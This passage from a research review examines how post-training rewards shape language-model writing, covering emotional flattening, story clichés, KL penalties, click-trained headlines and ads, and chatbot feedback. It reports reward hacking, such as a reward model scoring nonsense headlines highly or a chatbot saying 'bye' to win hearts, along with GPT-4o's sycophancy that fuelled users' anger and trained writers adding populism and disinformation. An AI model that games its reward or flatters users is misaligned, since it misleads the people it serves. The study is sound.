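A similar problem arose by accident at OpenAI, whose *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to fill their metaphors with goblins and gremlins. After GPT-5.1 came out, the word "goblin" became nearly three times as common in ChatGPT's answers. The company traced much of this to a reward meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, this reward tended to score answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins above other answers to the same problem. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, which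 works out at nearly 80 times as many per response as elsewhere.

Mentions of the creatures also spread to answers written without the personality, although the reward applied only to answers written with it. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both. OpenAI thinks later training can reinforce such a habit when developers reuse a model's outputs as example answers. It withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already begun training, and the example answers it was trained on often mentioned goblins, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to keep them out.

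## Conflict and emotion in text written by tuned models

Tuning could exaggerate a slight preference for or against drama, making a model's writing melodramatic or bland. The stories and summaries that tuned models write are mostly closer to bland. They contain less anger and surprise than base models' text, and sometimes less than human writing. They are not necessarily more cheerful, since a text can lose intensity without becoming more positive. It is also unclear whether raters caused the change, because much of it can happen before a model learns from any preference pairs.

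### One model at four stages of training

*Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared four versions of OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, each with 32 billion parameters. The first was the base model. The other three were taken after training on example answers, after DPO on preference pairs, and after a final stage of reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards. All four share an architecture and early training, so any differences must come from post-training or from how the researchers prompted them.

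The researchers cut off short stories by human authors after 40%, 60%, 80% and 90% of their sentences. Each version of OLMo wrote five continuations from every cut, and the researchers compared these with the author's own text. Most of the stories (3,023) appeared in the *New Yorker* between 1945 and 2019. Another 230 came from Tell Me a Story, a collection by writers who worked from prompts in guided workshops, and 100 came from StoryStar, a website where anyone can post fiction.

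A small model trained to recognise emotions gave each sentence one of 28 labels, which the researchers then grouped. The "conflict" group covers anger, annoyance, disapproval and disgust. The "surprise and curiosity" group also includes confusion and realisation. The table shows the percentage of sentences in each group for the *New Yorker* stories.

| Emotion in the sentence | Human authors | Base model | After example answers | After preference pairs | After the final stage |
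|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20.0 | 46.7 | 10.6 | 8.4 | 7.7 |
| Surprise and curiosity | 21.0 | 32.5 | 26.0 | 13.6 | 13.0 |
| Fear and nervousness | 8.0 | 2.1 | 8.6 | 10.2 | 10.3 |
| Sadness and loss | 8.6 | 2.0 | 9.0 | 11.0 | 10.9 |
| Warmth | 6.4 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| Neutral | 28.7 | 13.2 | 35.0 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

Conflict fell by 36 percentage points when the model learned from example answers, by about 2 when it learned from preference pairs, and by less than 1 in the final stage. Preference training had a much larger effect on surprise and curiosity, nearly halving them, and raised the share of neutral sentences by 8 points.

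The tuned stories were less intense than the human ones but not clearly more positive. Fear and sadness ended slightly above the human level, and warmth ended slightly below it. Human authors wrote 5.7 sentences of conflict, fear or sadness for every warm one, and the fully tuned model wrote 5.2. These groups exclude some positive emotions, such as excitement and amusement, but the leftover category that contains them made up about 7% of sentences in both the human and the tuned stories.

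Fear and sadness also rose during preference training itself, by 1.6 and 2.0 points. This is the only change at that stage that fits an inherited preference for negativity. The increases were small, and conflict fell at the same time, so the model may just have replaced angry characters with worried ones.

### How much of the fall preference training explains

The base model's 46.7% for conflict is an unusual baseline. Its sentences in the *New Yorker* continuations averaged about 41 words, compared with 16 for the human writers, and longer sentences have more chances to contain something angry. The researchers also generated text at a fairly high randomness setting, which can make a base model ramble. In the other two collections, the base model wrote about as much conflict as people did.

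| Collection | Human authors | Base model | After example answers | After preference pairs | After the final stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New Yorker* | 20.0 | 46.7 | 10.6 | 8.4 | 7.7 |
| Tell Me a Story | 11.2 | 12.2 | 8.2 | 6.4 | 5.9 |
| StoryStar | 9.9 | 9.7 | 8.4 | 5.8 | 5.2 |

Preference training reduced the percentage of conflict sentences by 21% in the *New Yorker* stories, 22% in Tell Me a Story and 31% in StoryStar. In StoryStar, it accounted for more than half of the total fall. These are the study's most useful figures for the fourth premise, that tuning carries a reward model's preferences into the policy's text. They suggest that the preference pairs pushed the model modestly away from conflict. They are weaker evidence about human raters, because developers of open models often have other language models choose between the answers.

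The comparison between the base model and the first tuned version isolates the effect of training less well, because the prompt also changed. The base model received only the unfinished story, while the tuned versions also received an instruction to conclude it in the same tone and at about a given length.

To check how much this mattered, Li and colleagues gave the base model a similar instruction. In the *New Yorker* stories, the combined share of conflict and surprise fell from 79.0% to 68.9%. Surprise rose, so conflict must have fallen by more than 10 points, over a quarter of the drop in the first table after training on example answers. In the other two collections, the instruction made almost no difference to the combined share. All three tuned versions received the same kind of prompt, so this problem does not affect the estimates for preference training.

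The classifier that labels emotions also makes mistakes. In a test on 1,000 sentences, it found only about half of those that should have counted as conflict. Li and colleagues calculate that such errors would make a real gap between human and tuned text look smaller but would not create a false one, assuming the classifier makes the same mistakes on both kinds of text.

A larger limitation is that the classifier labels one sentence at a time. It would probably label "She laid two places for dinner" as neutral even if the woman's husband had died that morning. Literary authors often imply emotion through context in this way, so a count of emotional sentences can miss much of a story's drama.

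The study's other main measure of flatness has a similar weakness. It measures how unevenly a story moves between topics, so a story scores low when the topic shifts by about the same amount from each sentence to the next. For the *New Yorker* stories, human authors averaged 0.105, while models averaged 0.089 after tuning on example answers and 0.081 after tuning on preference pairs.

In the human version of one of the researchers' examples, from a collection of amateur fiction, a snorkeller is floating happily when a bell calls everyone back to the boat for lunch. This version scores 0.42. In the tuned model's version, a shadow slides along the seabed and the narrator freezes, heart skipping. It scores only 0.11 because it keeps to a single mood, though many readers would find it more dramatic.

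### Less conflict than the base model, but not always less than people

Li and colleagues also compared base and tuned versions of three other models. The table gives the combined percentage of sentences labelled "conflict" or "surprise and curiosity", with the figure for human authors in brackets. The human figures vary slightly because they did not use exactly the same stories for every model.

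| Model | *New Yorker* | Tell Me a Story | StoryStar |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 32B | 79.2 → 20.7 (41.0) | 44.9 → 19.5 (26.5) | 33.4 → 17.3 (23.2) |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 67.6 → 38.9 (41.0) | 43.8 → 29.1 (25.4) | 30.0 → 28.6 (22.6) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4 → 35.3 (37.2) | 58.4 → 55.9 (25.4) | 57.2 → 55.8 (22.6) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.1 → 32.8 (33.1) | 48.0 → 27.9 (25.4) | 46.9 → 24.9 (22.6) |

The percentage fell after tuning in every case, though sometimes only very slightly. Only OLMo ended far below the human authors. The other three tuned models came close to the human level for *New Yorker* stories and stayed above it for amateur ones. Llama wrote more than twice as many of these sentences as the amateur authors did. The evidence that tuning reduces conflict and surprise is therefore much stronger than the evidence that tuned models write less of them than people do.

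This weakens Li and colleagues' argument that post-training overshoots, leaving OLMo's writing more muted than human writing and further from it than the base model's was. They offer it in reply to the possible objection that post-training only tones down a base model that overwrites, as a good editor would. Their figures for the *New Yorker* stories support the argument only for neutral sentences, and only narrowly, with the base model 15.5 points below the human level and the tuned model 16.4 points above it. For conflict, the distance from human writing shrank from about 27 points to 12.

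Li and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't identify what caused the changes. Annotators may reward conventional stories, or the example answers may contain so much practical prose that the model carries its style into fiction. The final training stage may also favour conventional structures, though it changed little in this study. Separating these explanations would require retraining the model with different data at each stage.

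### Happy endings and predictable ones

An earlier study, *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* (2024), did find that a tuned model's stories were more positive. Tian, Huang and colleagues collected 819 Wikipedia plot summaries of recent films, choosing little-known ones that GPT-4 was less likely to have memorised. They gave GPT-4 a reworded title, the opening situation and the genre of each film, and asked it to write its own plot. Annotators with a background in English or story analysis then classified 440 of the plots by how the main character's fortunes rise and fall.

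Two kinds of plot that end badly, those with a steady decline and those with a recovery before a final fall, made up 23.9% of the human plots but only 3.0% of GPT-4's. Plots that rise steadily from misery to success made up 4.4% of the human plots and 13.0% of GPT-4's. More than half of GPT-4's plots followed a single pattern, in which a character gets into trouble and then out of it.

Tian and colleagues had GPT-4 describe the main character's feelings in each sentence with three adjectives, then used a dictionary to score each adjective for valence (positivity) and arousal (intensity). GPT-4's plots were more positive and less intense than the human ones, and both gaps widened in the second half. The characters' worst setback and the climax also came earlier in GPT-4's plots, which left less time for suspense to build.

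OLMo's continuations lost intensity without clearly becoming more positive. The tasks may explain some of the difference from GPT-4, since OLMo had to continue someone else's story, often a gloomy one, while GPT-4 made up the whole plot. A story can also contain plenty of fear and still end happily, so counting sentences and classifying endings can give different results.

Tian and colleagues suggest that RLHF may have pushed GPT-4 towards positive stories, but they had no base model to compare it with. The result is also old, because they used the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Suspense and engagement improved by about 40% when the prompts included explicit guidance about turning points, so the result does not show that the model was unable to write suspense.

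*Spoiler Alert* (Sui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models with 100-Endings, a measure of tension. After each sentence of a story, a language model reads the story so far and guesses the ending 100 times. A second model checks each guess against the real continuation. The score is the proportion of guesses that are wrong.

| Stories | Average over the story | Average over the last fifth |
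|---|---|---|
| *New Yorker* | 0.765 | 0.607 |
| Tell Me a Story | 0.693 | 0.311 |
| StoryStar | 0.656 | 0.375 |
| Ten leading language models | 0.630 | 0.215 |

The language models' stories were the easiest to predict, especially near the end. Over the whole story, they were only slightly more predictable than the amateur fiction on StoryStar. Some of the gap could come from the measure itself, because the predictions are made by a language model, which may predict endings more easily when other language models wrote them.

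Tension in this sense is quite different from negativity or emotional intensity. A surreal *New Yorker* story with a talking dog and a guest who disappears during a flood has an average score of only 0.403, while a realist story in a cool, detached style scores 0.925. A predictable tragedy would score lower than an unpredictable comedy.

Five expert readers also rated six machine-written stories for tension. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the scores, which is encouraging but not statistically significant with so few stories.

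Sui and colleagues did not test base models either, so the low scores may not come from tuning. They found that the models could do better with more guidance. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 first planned in detail what to reveal and what to withhold, based on the structure of a professional story, its score for the last fifth rose from 0.137 to 0.340. Like GPT-4, it could write more tension than it did by default.

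### Elias and the lighthouse

Preference data may influence what stories are about as well as how they feel. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models by different developers, using simple requests such as "Write a story". At least one of 11 words, including "lighthouse", "keeper", "clockmaker" and the name Elias, appeared in 88.3% of the stories. About half the stories had a lighthouse, and more than half of Claude Haiku 4.5's were titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

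The name Elias was about 900 times as common in these stories as in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels. Hamilton and Mimno searched the published training data of OLMo 3 to find out where the words came from. The words were rare in the web pages and books used to train the base model but more common in the stories used for post-training, where their frequency differed by stage.

| Stage of post-training | Stories in the data | Stories with at least one of the 11 words |
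|---|---|---|
| Example answers | 68,674 | 3.0% |
| Preference pairs | 6,876 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 10.9% |

This suggests that preference data played a role, but it does not prove that raters preferred lighthouses. Hamilton and Mimno counted only the chosen answer in each pair. If the rejected answers mentioned lighthouses just as often, the pairs would not have trained the model to favor them. Even 8% is also far below half. Raters' liking for familiar text, or tuning that multiplies the probability of high-scoring answers, could explain some of the difference, but the study tested neither explanation.

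Hamilton and Mimno suggest another possibility. Many stories in the post-training data are fan fiction with copyrighted characters or contain crude humour and adult content. Developers train models to avoid such material, and a lonely man tending a lamp may be one of the safest subjects left. If this explanation is right, some of the gentleness of machine-written stories comes from rules about harmful or copyrighted content rather than from raters' feelings about drama. Hamilton and Mimno offer this as speculation and did not measure the emotional tone of the stories.

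### Summaries and the KL puzzle

Emotional skew is easier to detect in a summary than in a story, because the original text shows how much emotion the summary should convey. If a Reddit user describes a terrifying night and the summary mentions "some difficulties", the summary is skewed towards calm.

In *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, Krasitskii and colleagues measured changes in emotional wording and attributed them to different parts of the training objective. They trained versions of Llama and Mistral to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, all with a clearly positive or negative tone. Compared with models that had learned only from example summaries, reinforcement learning reduced the variance of the summaries' sentiment scores by 30 to 40%, and DPO reduced it by 25 to 30%.

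Variance measures how widely the scores spread, so it would fall whether the summaries all became mild or all became equally glowing. The researchers' human evaluation suggests that they became milder. Three annotators compared 50 pairs, and the average expressiveness rating fell from 3.4 before reinforcement learning to 2.1 after it. The study gives no average sentiment for either set, so the summaries could also have become slightly more positive or negative.

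Krasitskii and colleagues argue that the KL penalty suppresses emotional words because they are riskier choices. They tested several values of β, which sets the strength of the penalty in PPO and plays a similar role in DPO.

| Training | β | Sentiment variance | Change from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example summaries only (the reference model) | – | 0.210 | – |
| PPO | 0.05 | 0.184 | −12% |
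| PPO | 0.10 | 0.121 | −42% |
| PPO | 0.20 | 0.073 | −65% |
| DPO | 0.1 | 0.168 | −20% |
| DPO | 0.2 | 0.152 | −28% |
| DPO | 0.5 | 0.141 | −33% |

Variance falls as β rises, which seems to support their explanation, but a stronger penalty should have had the opposite effect. The penalty is meant to keep the policy close to the reference model, as *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) also explains. As β grows, the factor exp(reward/β) in the ideal policy approaches 1 for every answer, so the policy's sentiment variance should approach the reference model's 0.210. In the experiments it fell steadily further below that value, to 0.073 at the strongest PPO setting.

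A second measure, ROUGE-L, has the same problem. It measures how much a summary overlaps with one written by a person. The reference model scored 35.8. With PPO, the score rose to 36.2, 36.8 and 37.1 as the penalty became stronger, although a stronger penalty should have brought it back towards 35.8.

Nor does a KL penalty discourage rare words in themselves. Suppose the reference model uses the word "devastating" in 2% of its summaries. A policy that also uses it in 2% pays nothing, however rare or emotional the word is. If the policy stops using the word altogether, the cost is

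−ln(0.98) ≈ 0.02

and if it uses the word in 20% of summaries, the cost is

0.2 × ln(0.20/0.02) + 0.8 × ln(0.80/0.98) ≈ 0.30

The penalty for dropping a rare word is therefore about 15 times smaller than the penalty for using it ten times as often. This difference could help explain how a reward model that scores emotional language only slightly lower can remove it, since the penalty does little to stop rare words from disappearing. It can't explain why a stronger penalty would remove more of them.

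The attribution results do not solve the puzzle. They indicate that the KL penalty mostly made emotional words less likely, but a KL penalty does this only to words that the policy already uses more than the reference model does. Something else, presumably the reward, would first have had to make the summaries more emotional. The penalty could then have cancelled some of that increase, but it could not have made the summaries less emotional than the reference model's.

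*Multilingual Sentiment-Aware Text Summarization* (2026), a companion study by Krasitskii and colleagues, estimates that the penalty caused 62% of the total suppression of emotional words. Their other paper puts the penalty's share at about 82%, but that figure is the negative part of the penalty's own influence.

The two studies also report different results for the reward model. One found that it discouraged emotional words slightly more than it encouraged them. The other found that it encouraged both positive and negative words slightly more than neutral ones. If the second result is right, the reward and the penalty should have balanced at a higher level of emotion than the reference model's.

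The companion study found lower sentiment variance in the summaries than in the source texts in all eight languages it covers. The variance fell from 0.72 to 0.54 in English and from 0.64 to 0.40 in Hungarian. These figures are on a different scale from those in the table above. They also compare summaries with the original texts, so some of the loss may come from shortening rather than from preferences. The researchers made the non-English versions by machine translation, which may itself have weakened some of the emotion.

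The strongest evidence that the penalty is to blame comes from an experiment in which Krasitskii and colleagues relaxed it for emotional words only. Reducing the penalty by 30% raised the variance from 0.121 to 0.158, and halving it raised the variance to 0.167, about halfway back to the reference model's level. Weakening the penalty did bring back some emotion, but this result has the same difficulty as the original one, because a weaker penalty should let the policy move further from the reference model, not bring it closer.

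One possible explanation is that the penalty used a more neutral reference model than the one with a variance of 0.210. Another is that the software calculated the penalty incorrectly. A KL penalty compares the policy's probabilities with the reference model's. If part of that comparison were missing, the penalty could have rewarded the policy for choosing the words to which the reference model gave the highest probability. A higher β would then produce more predictable and probably more neutral summaries, as happened here, although this error would not explain the DPO results. A good first check would be to measure how far each policy moved from its reference model. If the distance grew with β, the penalty was not working as intended.

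The loss of emotion is more believable than the explanation for it, since human annotators noticed the loss and it appeared with both PPO and DPO. But without a convincing cause, we can infer little from it about what the reward model learned from raters.

### Expecting conflict and expressing distress

Tuned models may also differ in how much conflict they expect between people. In *Deal, or no deal (or who knows)?*, Sicilia, Kim and colleagues (2024) gave language models the beginnings of real conversations and asked how likely particular outcomes were, such as a deal or a personal attack. They found that, compared with the other models, GPT-4 was biased against predicting personal attacks.

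In one example, two people argue about whether a section on Azeris belongs in an article. GPT-4 put the chance of a personal attack at 25%, and the largest Llama 2 model put it at 60%. The conversation did end in an attack. A model that predicts arguments will end without an attack might also write stories in which they do, though nobody appears to have tested this. The comparison was between different companies' models, not between a base model and its tuned version, so GPT-4's lower estimate may have nothing to do with preference training.

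Post-training does not always make a model calmer. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) studied distress-like language in models' responses. To compare base and tuned versions of Gemma, OLMo and Qwen fairly, the researchers gave each one the beginning of a response and measured the emotion in its continuation. Some openings stopped after 20 tokens, to test whether the model would introduce negative emotion by itself. Others stopped where emotional language first appeared, to test whether the model would keep it going.

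Post-training amplified the distress in Gemma. The comparison covers post-training as a whole, so it does not show whether example answers, preference data or reinforcement learning was responsible. In Li and colleagues' experiment, tuning reduced the conflict and surprise in a Gemma model's stories by 20 to 22 percentage points in all three collections.

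## Training on clicks, votes and engagement

Raters prefer friendly answers when asked to judge them, but attention signals such as clicks can favour the opposite. On social media, these signals favour anger and political hostility. It is less clear whether a language model tuned on them would write alarming text. Models that wrote for a simulated electorate became somewhat more inflammatory in one experiment, but chatbots tuned on users' reactions became more cheerful or too agreeable.

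### What an engagement algorithm chooses

In April 2023, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would reply to a tweet, retweet it or spend at least two minutes on it. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared the algorithm's choices with a chronological feed. They recruited 806 American users in February 2023 and collected, for each user, the ten tweets the algorithm would have shown first and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users saw these tweets in random order and reported what emotions the author of each expressed, how the tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see others like it.

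Each participant rated tweets from both feeds, so differences between participants cannot explain the results. The table shows, in standard deviations, how the algorithm's tweets differed from the chronological ones.

| Measure | Difference from the chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anxiety expressed by the author | +0.23 |
| Sadness expressed by the author | +0.22 |
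| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Reader wants more tweets like this | +0.06 |
| Reader wants more tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |

On Twitter, anger increased about twice as much as sadness or anxiety. On Upworthy, sad words attracted clicks, but angry words had no clear effect. The difference may arise because Twitter counted angry replies to tweets as engagement, whereas Upworthy counted clicks on headlines, which don't let readers reply.

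The last row of the table matters most for reward models. The algorithm chose political tweets that users wanted less than those in the chronological feed. Yet in Twitter's own randomised experiments, which Milli and colleagues cite, people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than with the chronological feed.

### Clicking on one thing and endorsing another

Economists distinguish "revealed preference", what people's actions imply they want, from "stated preference", what people say they want. The two can differ even when people are honest, because lingering over a tweet requires no decision, and people reply to things they hate as well as things they like.

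Suppose someone replies to 3% of furious tweets and 1% of calm ones. When asked, the same person says they want to see more tweets like 30% of the furious ones and 50% of the calm ones. If the chance of choosing a tweet is proportional to these rates, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the replies would score furious tweets 1.10 higher than calm ones (ln(3/1)). A model fitted to the stated wishes would score them 0.51 lower (ln(50/30)). Suppose also that a language model writes furious posts 10% of the time. With β at 0.5, ideal tuning on the replies would raise that share to 50%, while ideal tuning on the stated wishes would reduce it to about 4%.

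Stated preferences can also be unreliable. People may say they want thoughtful, civil posts because they wish they did. In that case, their behaviour may be a better guide to what they enjoy, and Twitter's figures for time spent could support that view. Milli and colleagues reduced this problem by asking participants about specific tweets they had just read rather than about their general reading habits.

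Participants' answers were partisan. The researchers used them to build a third feed from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see. It contained less anger, sadness, anxiety and hostility than the algorithm's feed, but nearly all the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. People who were only trying to look virtuous would presumably have rejected both kinds of attack.

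Training on judgments could therefore remove some of the hostility that training on engagement rewards, while keeping the hostility that raters agree with. Milli and colleagues also tried a version of the third feed that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets. This version greatly reduced hostility without showing people more posts from their own side. These results are exploratory, and each feed drew on only about 20 tweets, half of which the engagement algorithm had chosen. That pool may have contained too few respectful posts from political opponents for anyone to ask for more of them.

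### Writing for simulated voters and readers

Twitter's algorithm can only choose among posts that people have written. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested what happens when language models learn to write for an audience's approval. Two models with about 8 billion parameters each, one Qwen and one Llama, wrote sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign messages for real congressional candidates and social media posts about news articles.

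Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played the 20 characters in the audience. Each character read two messages, commented on them and picked one. In one training method, the writer learned to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred. In the other, it also learned to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou then had GPT-4o check messages about 1,024 new products, candidates or articles for several kinds of harmful content. The table gives the percentage of messages with each problem.

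| Problem | Model | Before training | Trained on choices | Trained on choices and comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales claims | Qwen | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Misleading sales claims | Llama | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Populist campaign rhetoric | Qwen | 26.7 | 30.0 | 29.9 |
| Populist campaign rhetoric | Llama | 23.0 | 24.5 | 25.0 |
| Campaign disinformation | Qwen | 5.7 | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Campaign disinformation | Llama | 5.1 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
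| Social media disinformation | Qwen | 1.7 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| Social media disinformation | Llama | 7.8 | 6.6 | 5.5 |

The paper's most striking figure is a 188.6% increase in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts (about 17 to about 49 in 1,024). The absolute increase is still substantial, but Llama's rate fell from 7.8% to 5.5% under the same training. Qwen's populist rhetoric rose by only 12.5% in relative terms, but its increase of 3.3 percentage points was slightly larger than the increase in disinformation.

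Populism is the measure closest to drama, because it includes language that sets ordinary people against an enemy. Before training, one candidate's message called him a defender of the Constitution, and after training it described an assault on the Constitution by the "radical progressive left". Inflammatory language and factual errors can occur separately. In a post about a bombing in the Pakistani city of Quetta, the trained Qwen or Llama model gave the death toll as 80 when the article said at least 78. GPT-4o counted this as disinformation, though it hardly makes the post more dramatic.

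The result for populism was also more consistent than the result for disinformation. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and other demographic details instead of biographies. A single rise of 3.3 points in about a thousand messages could be chance, but populism rose in every combination of model, training method and audience. With the demographic audience, campaign disinformation did not increase on average, and social media disinformation fell in three of the four cases.

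Inflammatory language probably explains only part of the trained models' success. After training on choices and comments, Llama's campaign messages won 54.9% of votes against the untrained model's, while the share of its messages that were populist rose by about 2 points. Even if every additional populist message had won all its votes instead of half, this would explain only about 1 of the 4.9 points above 50%. Messages that were already populist could have become more intense, but the models may also have learned to write clearer or more specific appeals.

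The abstract pairs that 4.9-point gain in votes, which was Llama's, with a 12.5% rise in populism and a 22.3% rise in disinformation, which were both Qwen's. Combining results from two models makes the link look stronger than it is.

El and Zou tested only the sales pitches on human participants. In 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), people said the trained Llama model's pitch would make them more likely to buy the product than the untrained model's. This suggests that GPT-4o-mini was a fair stand-in for shoppers. It does not show that real voters would favor populist messages or that real readers would favor false posts. Readers who already know the facts might respond badly to such posts.

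The experiment also differs from training on clicks because the simulated audience read both messages in full and gave reasons, so its choices took the form of judgments. Those judgments still favoured slightly more populism, perhaps because the characters were choosing a candidate rather than a helpful answer. The kind of choice raters are asked to make may therefore matter as much as whether the data records attention or judgment.

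### Headlines and advertisements

Most systems that write headlines have learned from something other than clicks, although headline writing seems the most likely place to find a model that has learned drama from them. In *Clickbait?*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019) built a headline generator with a reward for sensationalism. They trained the scoring model to distinguish headlines that had attracted many comments on Tencent News, a Chinese news site, from plain headlines written by a summarisation program. The scoring model agreed with human labels of "sensational" or "not sensational" 65% of the time.

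Training the generator on this score alone produced nonsense. One headline about wearable devices trailed off into "this message message pity introduction", and the scoring model gave it 0.99996 out of 1. The researchers therefore trained the generator to imitate existing headlines when those were already sensational, and to maximise the score mainly when they were dull. Annotators judged 60.8% of the resulting headlines sensational, roughly the same as for headlines written by people (57.8%) and more than for those from the original summarisation program (42.6%).

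Its headlines were not always more negative. The summarisation program produced a headline about "the trap of economic recovery in India", while the sensational version was a question about whether India would become the next China. The generator also added numbers, questions or strong emotion, such as "In Serious Trouble!" in front of a report about a faulty Nikon camera. A model can evidently learn to attract attention through curiosity or excitement as well as alarm. The scoring model may also have partly learned to recognise human writing, since all its examples of plain headlines were machine-generated.

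*LOLA* used real clicks from Upworthy's headline tests to choose between headlines rather than write them. The study's best language model, a version of Llama 3 tuned on the click data, picked the winning headline in 46.9% of tests, modestly better than guessing.

Chance alone would commonly move a typical Upworthy headline's total up or down by about seven clicks, far more than one negative word would. A model needs thousands of headline tests to learn such a small preference for negative words, and it may learn stronger patterns first.

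The closest match to ordinary reward-model training comes from advertising. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a system at Meta. Advertisers often test several texts with the same picture, title and target audience. Meta turned these tests into preference pairs, marking the text with the higher click rate as the winner. It trained a Bradley-Terry reward model on the pairs and used it to tune a Llama 2 model. The tuning included a KL penalty, and also a length penalty because the Llama model tended to write too much.

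In a ten-week randomised trial with 34,849 advertisers, those given AdLlama had a click rate of about 3.3%, compared with 3.1% for those whose model had only imitated example advertisements, a relative increase of 6.7%. If the Upworthy effect compounded, three extra negative words in a headline would produce a similar gain. This comparison gives only a sense of scale, because the trial's main results concern clicks and how often advertisers used the suggestions, not tone. Advertisers also had to approve each text before anyone saw it, and a business such as a bakery would be unlikely to approve a frightening one.

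The survey *Natural Language Generation for Advertising* (2023) describes a system from 2019, before AdLlama, whose reward was a predicted click rate. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025) aimed for higher click rates than advertisements written by people get. *RELATE* (2026) combines creative quality and diversity with the conversion rate, which measures how often an advertisement leads to a purchase or another action the advertiser wants. Rewarding conversions could discourage misleading drama, since people who click out of alarm may not buy anything.

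Aperstein, Halifa and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait*, try to make headlines more appealing without exaggeration. They leave the language model's training alone and adjust its choice of each word as it writes:

adjusted score = log-probability + λ₁ × appeal − λ₂ × clickbait

One small model estimates how strongly a headline uses chosen techniques, such as arousing curiosity, and another estimates the probability that it is clickbait. Neither was trained on data from readers. The researchers took neutral Reuters headlines and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite them as clickbait. The clickbait detector separated the originals from the rewrites almost perfectly, but this may only mean that it recognises the way GPT-4o-mini writes clickbait.

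The published examples do not show that the penalty reliably makes headlines calmer. One neutral headline was about Lockheed Martin winning a $450 million Pentagon contract. Without the penalty, the rewritten version was a question about what was behind the investment. With it, the headline became a question about what the lucrative deal would cost taxpayers, which adds a conflict that was not in the original.

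The formula may be one reason. The clickbait estimate runs from 0 to 1, and λ₂ was 1 in these examples, so at each step the penalty can make a word at most e, or about 2.7, times less likely relative to an alternative. Once a headline looks like clickbait, every possible next word may receive nearly the same penalty, so the penalty has little effect on which word is chosen. Aperstein and colleagues did not test the headlines on readers or measure clicks.

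| System | Source of the training signal | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Heavily commented headlines and machine summaries | Writes headlines |
| *LOLA* | Real clicks on Upworthy | Chooses headlines |
| Jiang and colleagues | Real clicks on Facebook | Writes advertisements |
| Aperstein and colleagues | Clickbait written by a language model | Rewrites headlines |

None of these studies tests the inheritance argument directly. A direct test would involve training a model to write news using a reward learned from real clicks, then measuring how negative or alarming its writing becomes.

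### Hearts and thumbs

Reactions to chatbot answers fall between clicks and careful judgments. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a reply from Meta's chatbot would get a heart, a reaction that users can attach to it. Only about one message in a thousand receives a heart, but the researchers increased the share to 10% in their million training examples.

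They then tuned a chatbot on rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts at the same time. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, giving hearts a small weight increased the rate of heart reactions by 9.7%. Tripling the weight increased it by 28%, from about 1 to 1.28 per 1,000 replies. The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone with more exclamation marks. Average length changed by no more than 2%, so longer answers do not explain the result.

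The version with the larger weight also began saying goodbye for no reason. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and in some conversations the chatbot said it at every turn. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one, and the reward model learned to score farewells highly. A reward model trained on clicks could overrate dramatic headlines in the same way, if editors tend to give their most dramatic headlines to their most interesting stories.

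These results are evidence against a drift towards negativity, but they partly reflect the choice of signal. A heart expresses affection, so someone who is grateful for a chatbot's warning that two medicines are dangerous together may still not send one. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because hearts tended to accompany encouraging replies, and they warn that the reward model mainly captures positive tone.

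A thumbs-up is less tied to affection, and OpenAI's experience suggests that training on it carries a different danger, sycophancy. On 25 April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it had made the model too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and described the answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous".

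The reported fault was excessive agreement rather than alarmism, but OpenAI's list of the model's errors includes validating doubts, "fueling anger" and reinforcing negative emotions. A model that agrees with everyone matches each user's mood, so it might have given someone furious with a sister more reasons to be angry.

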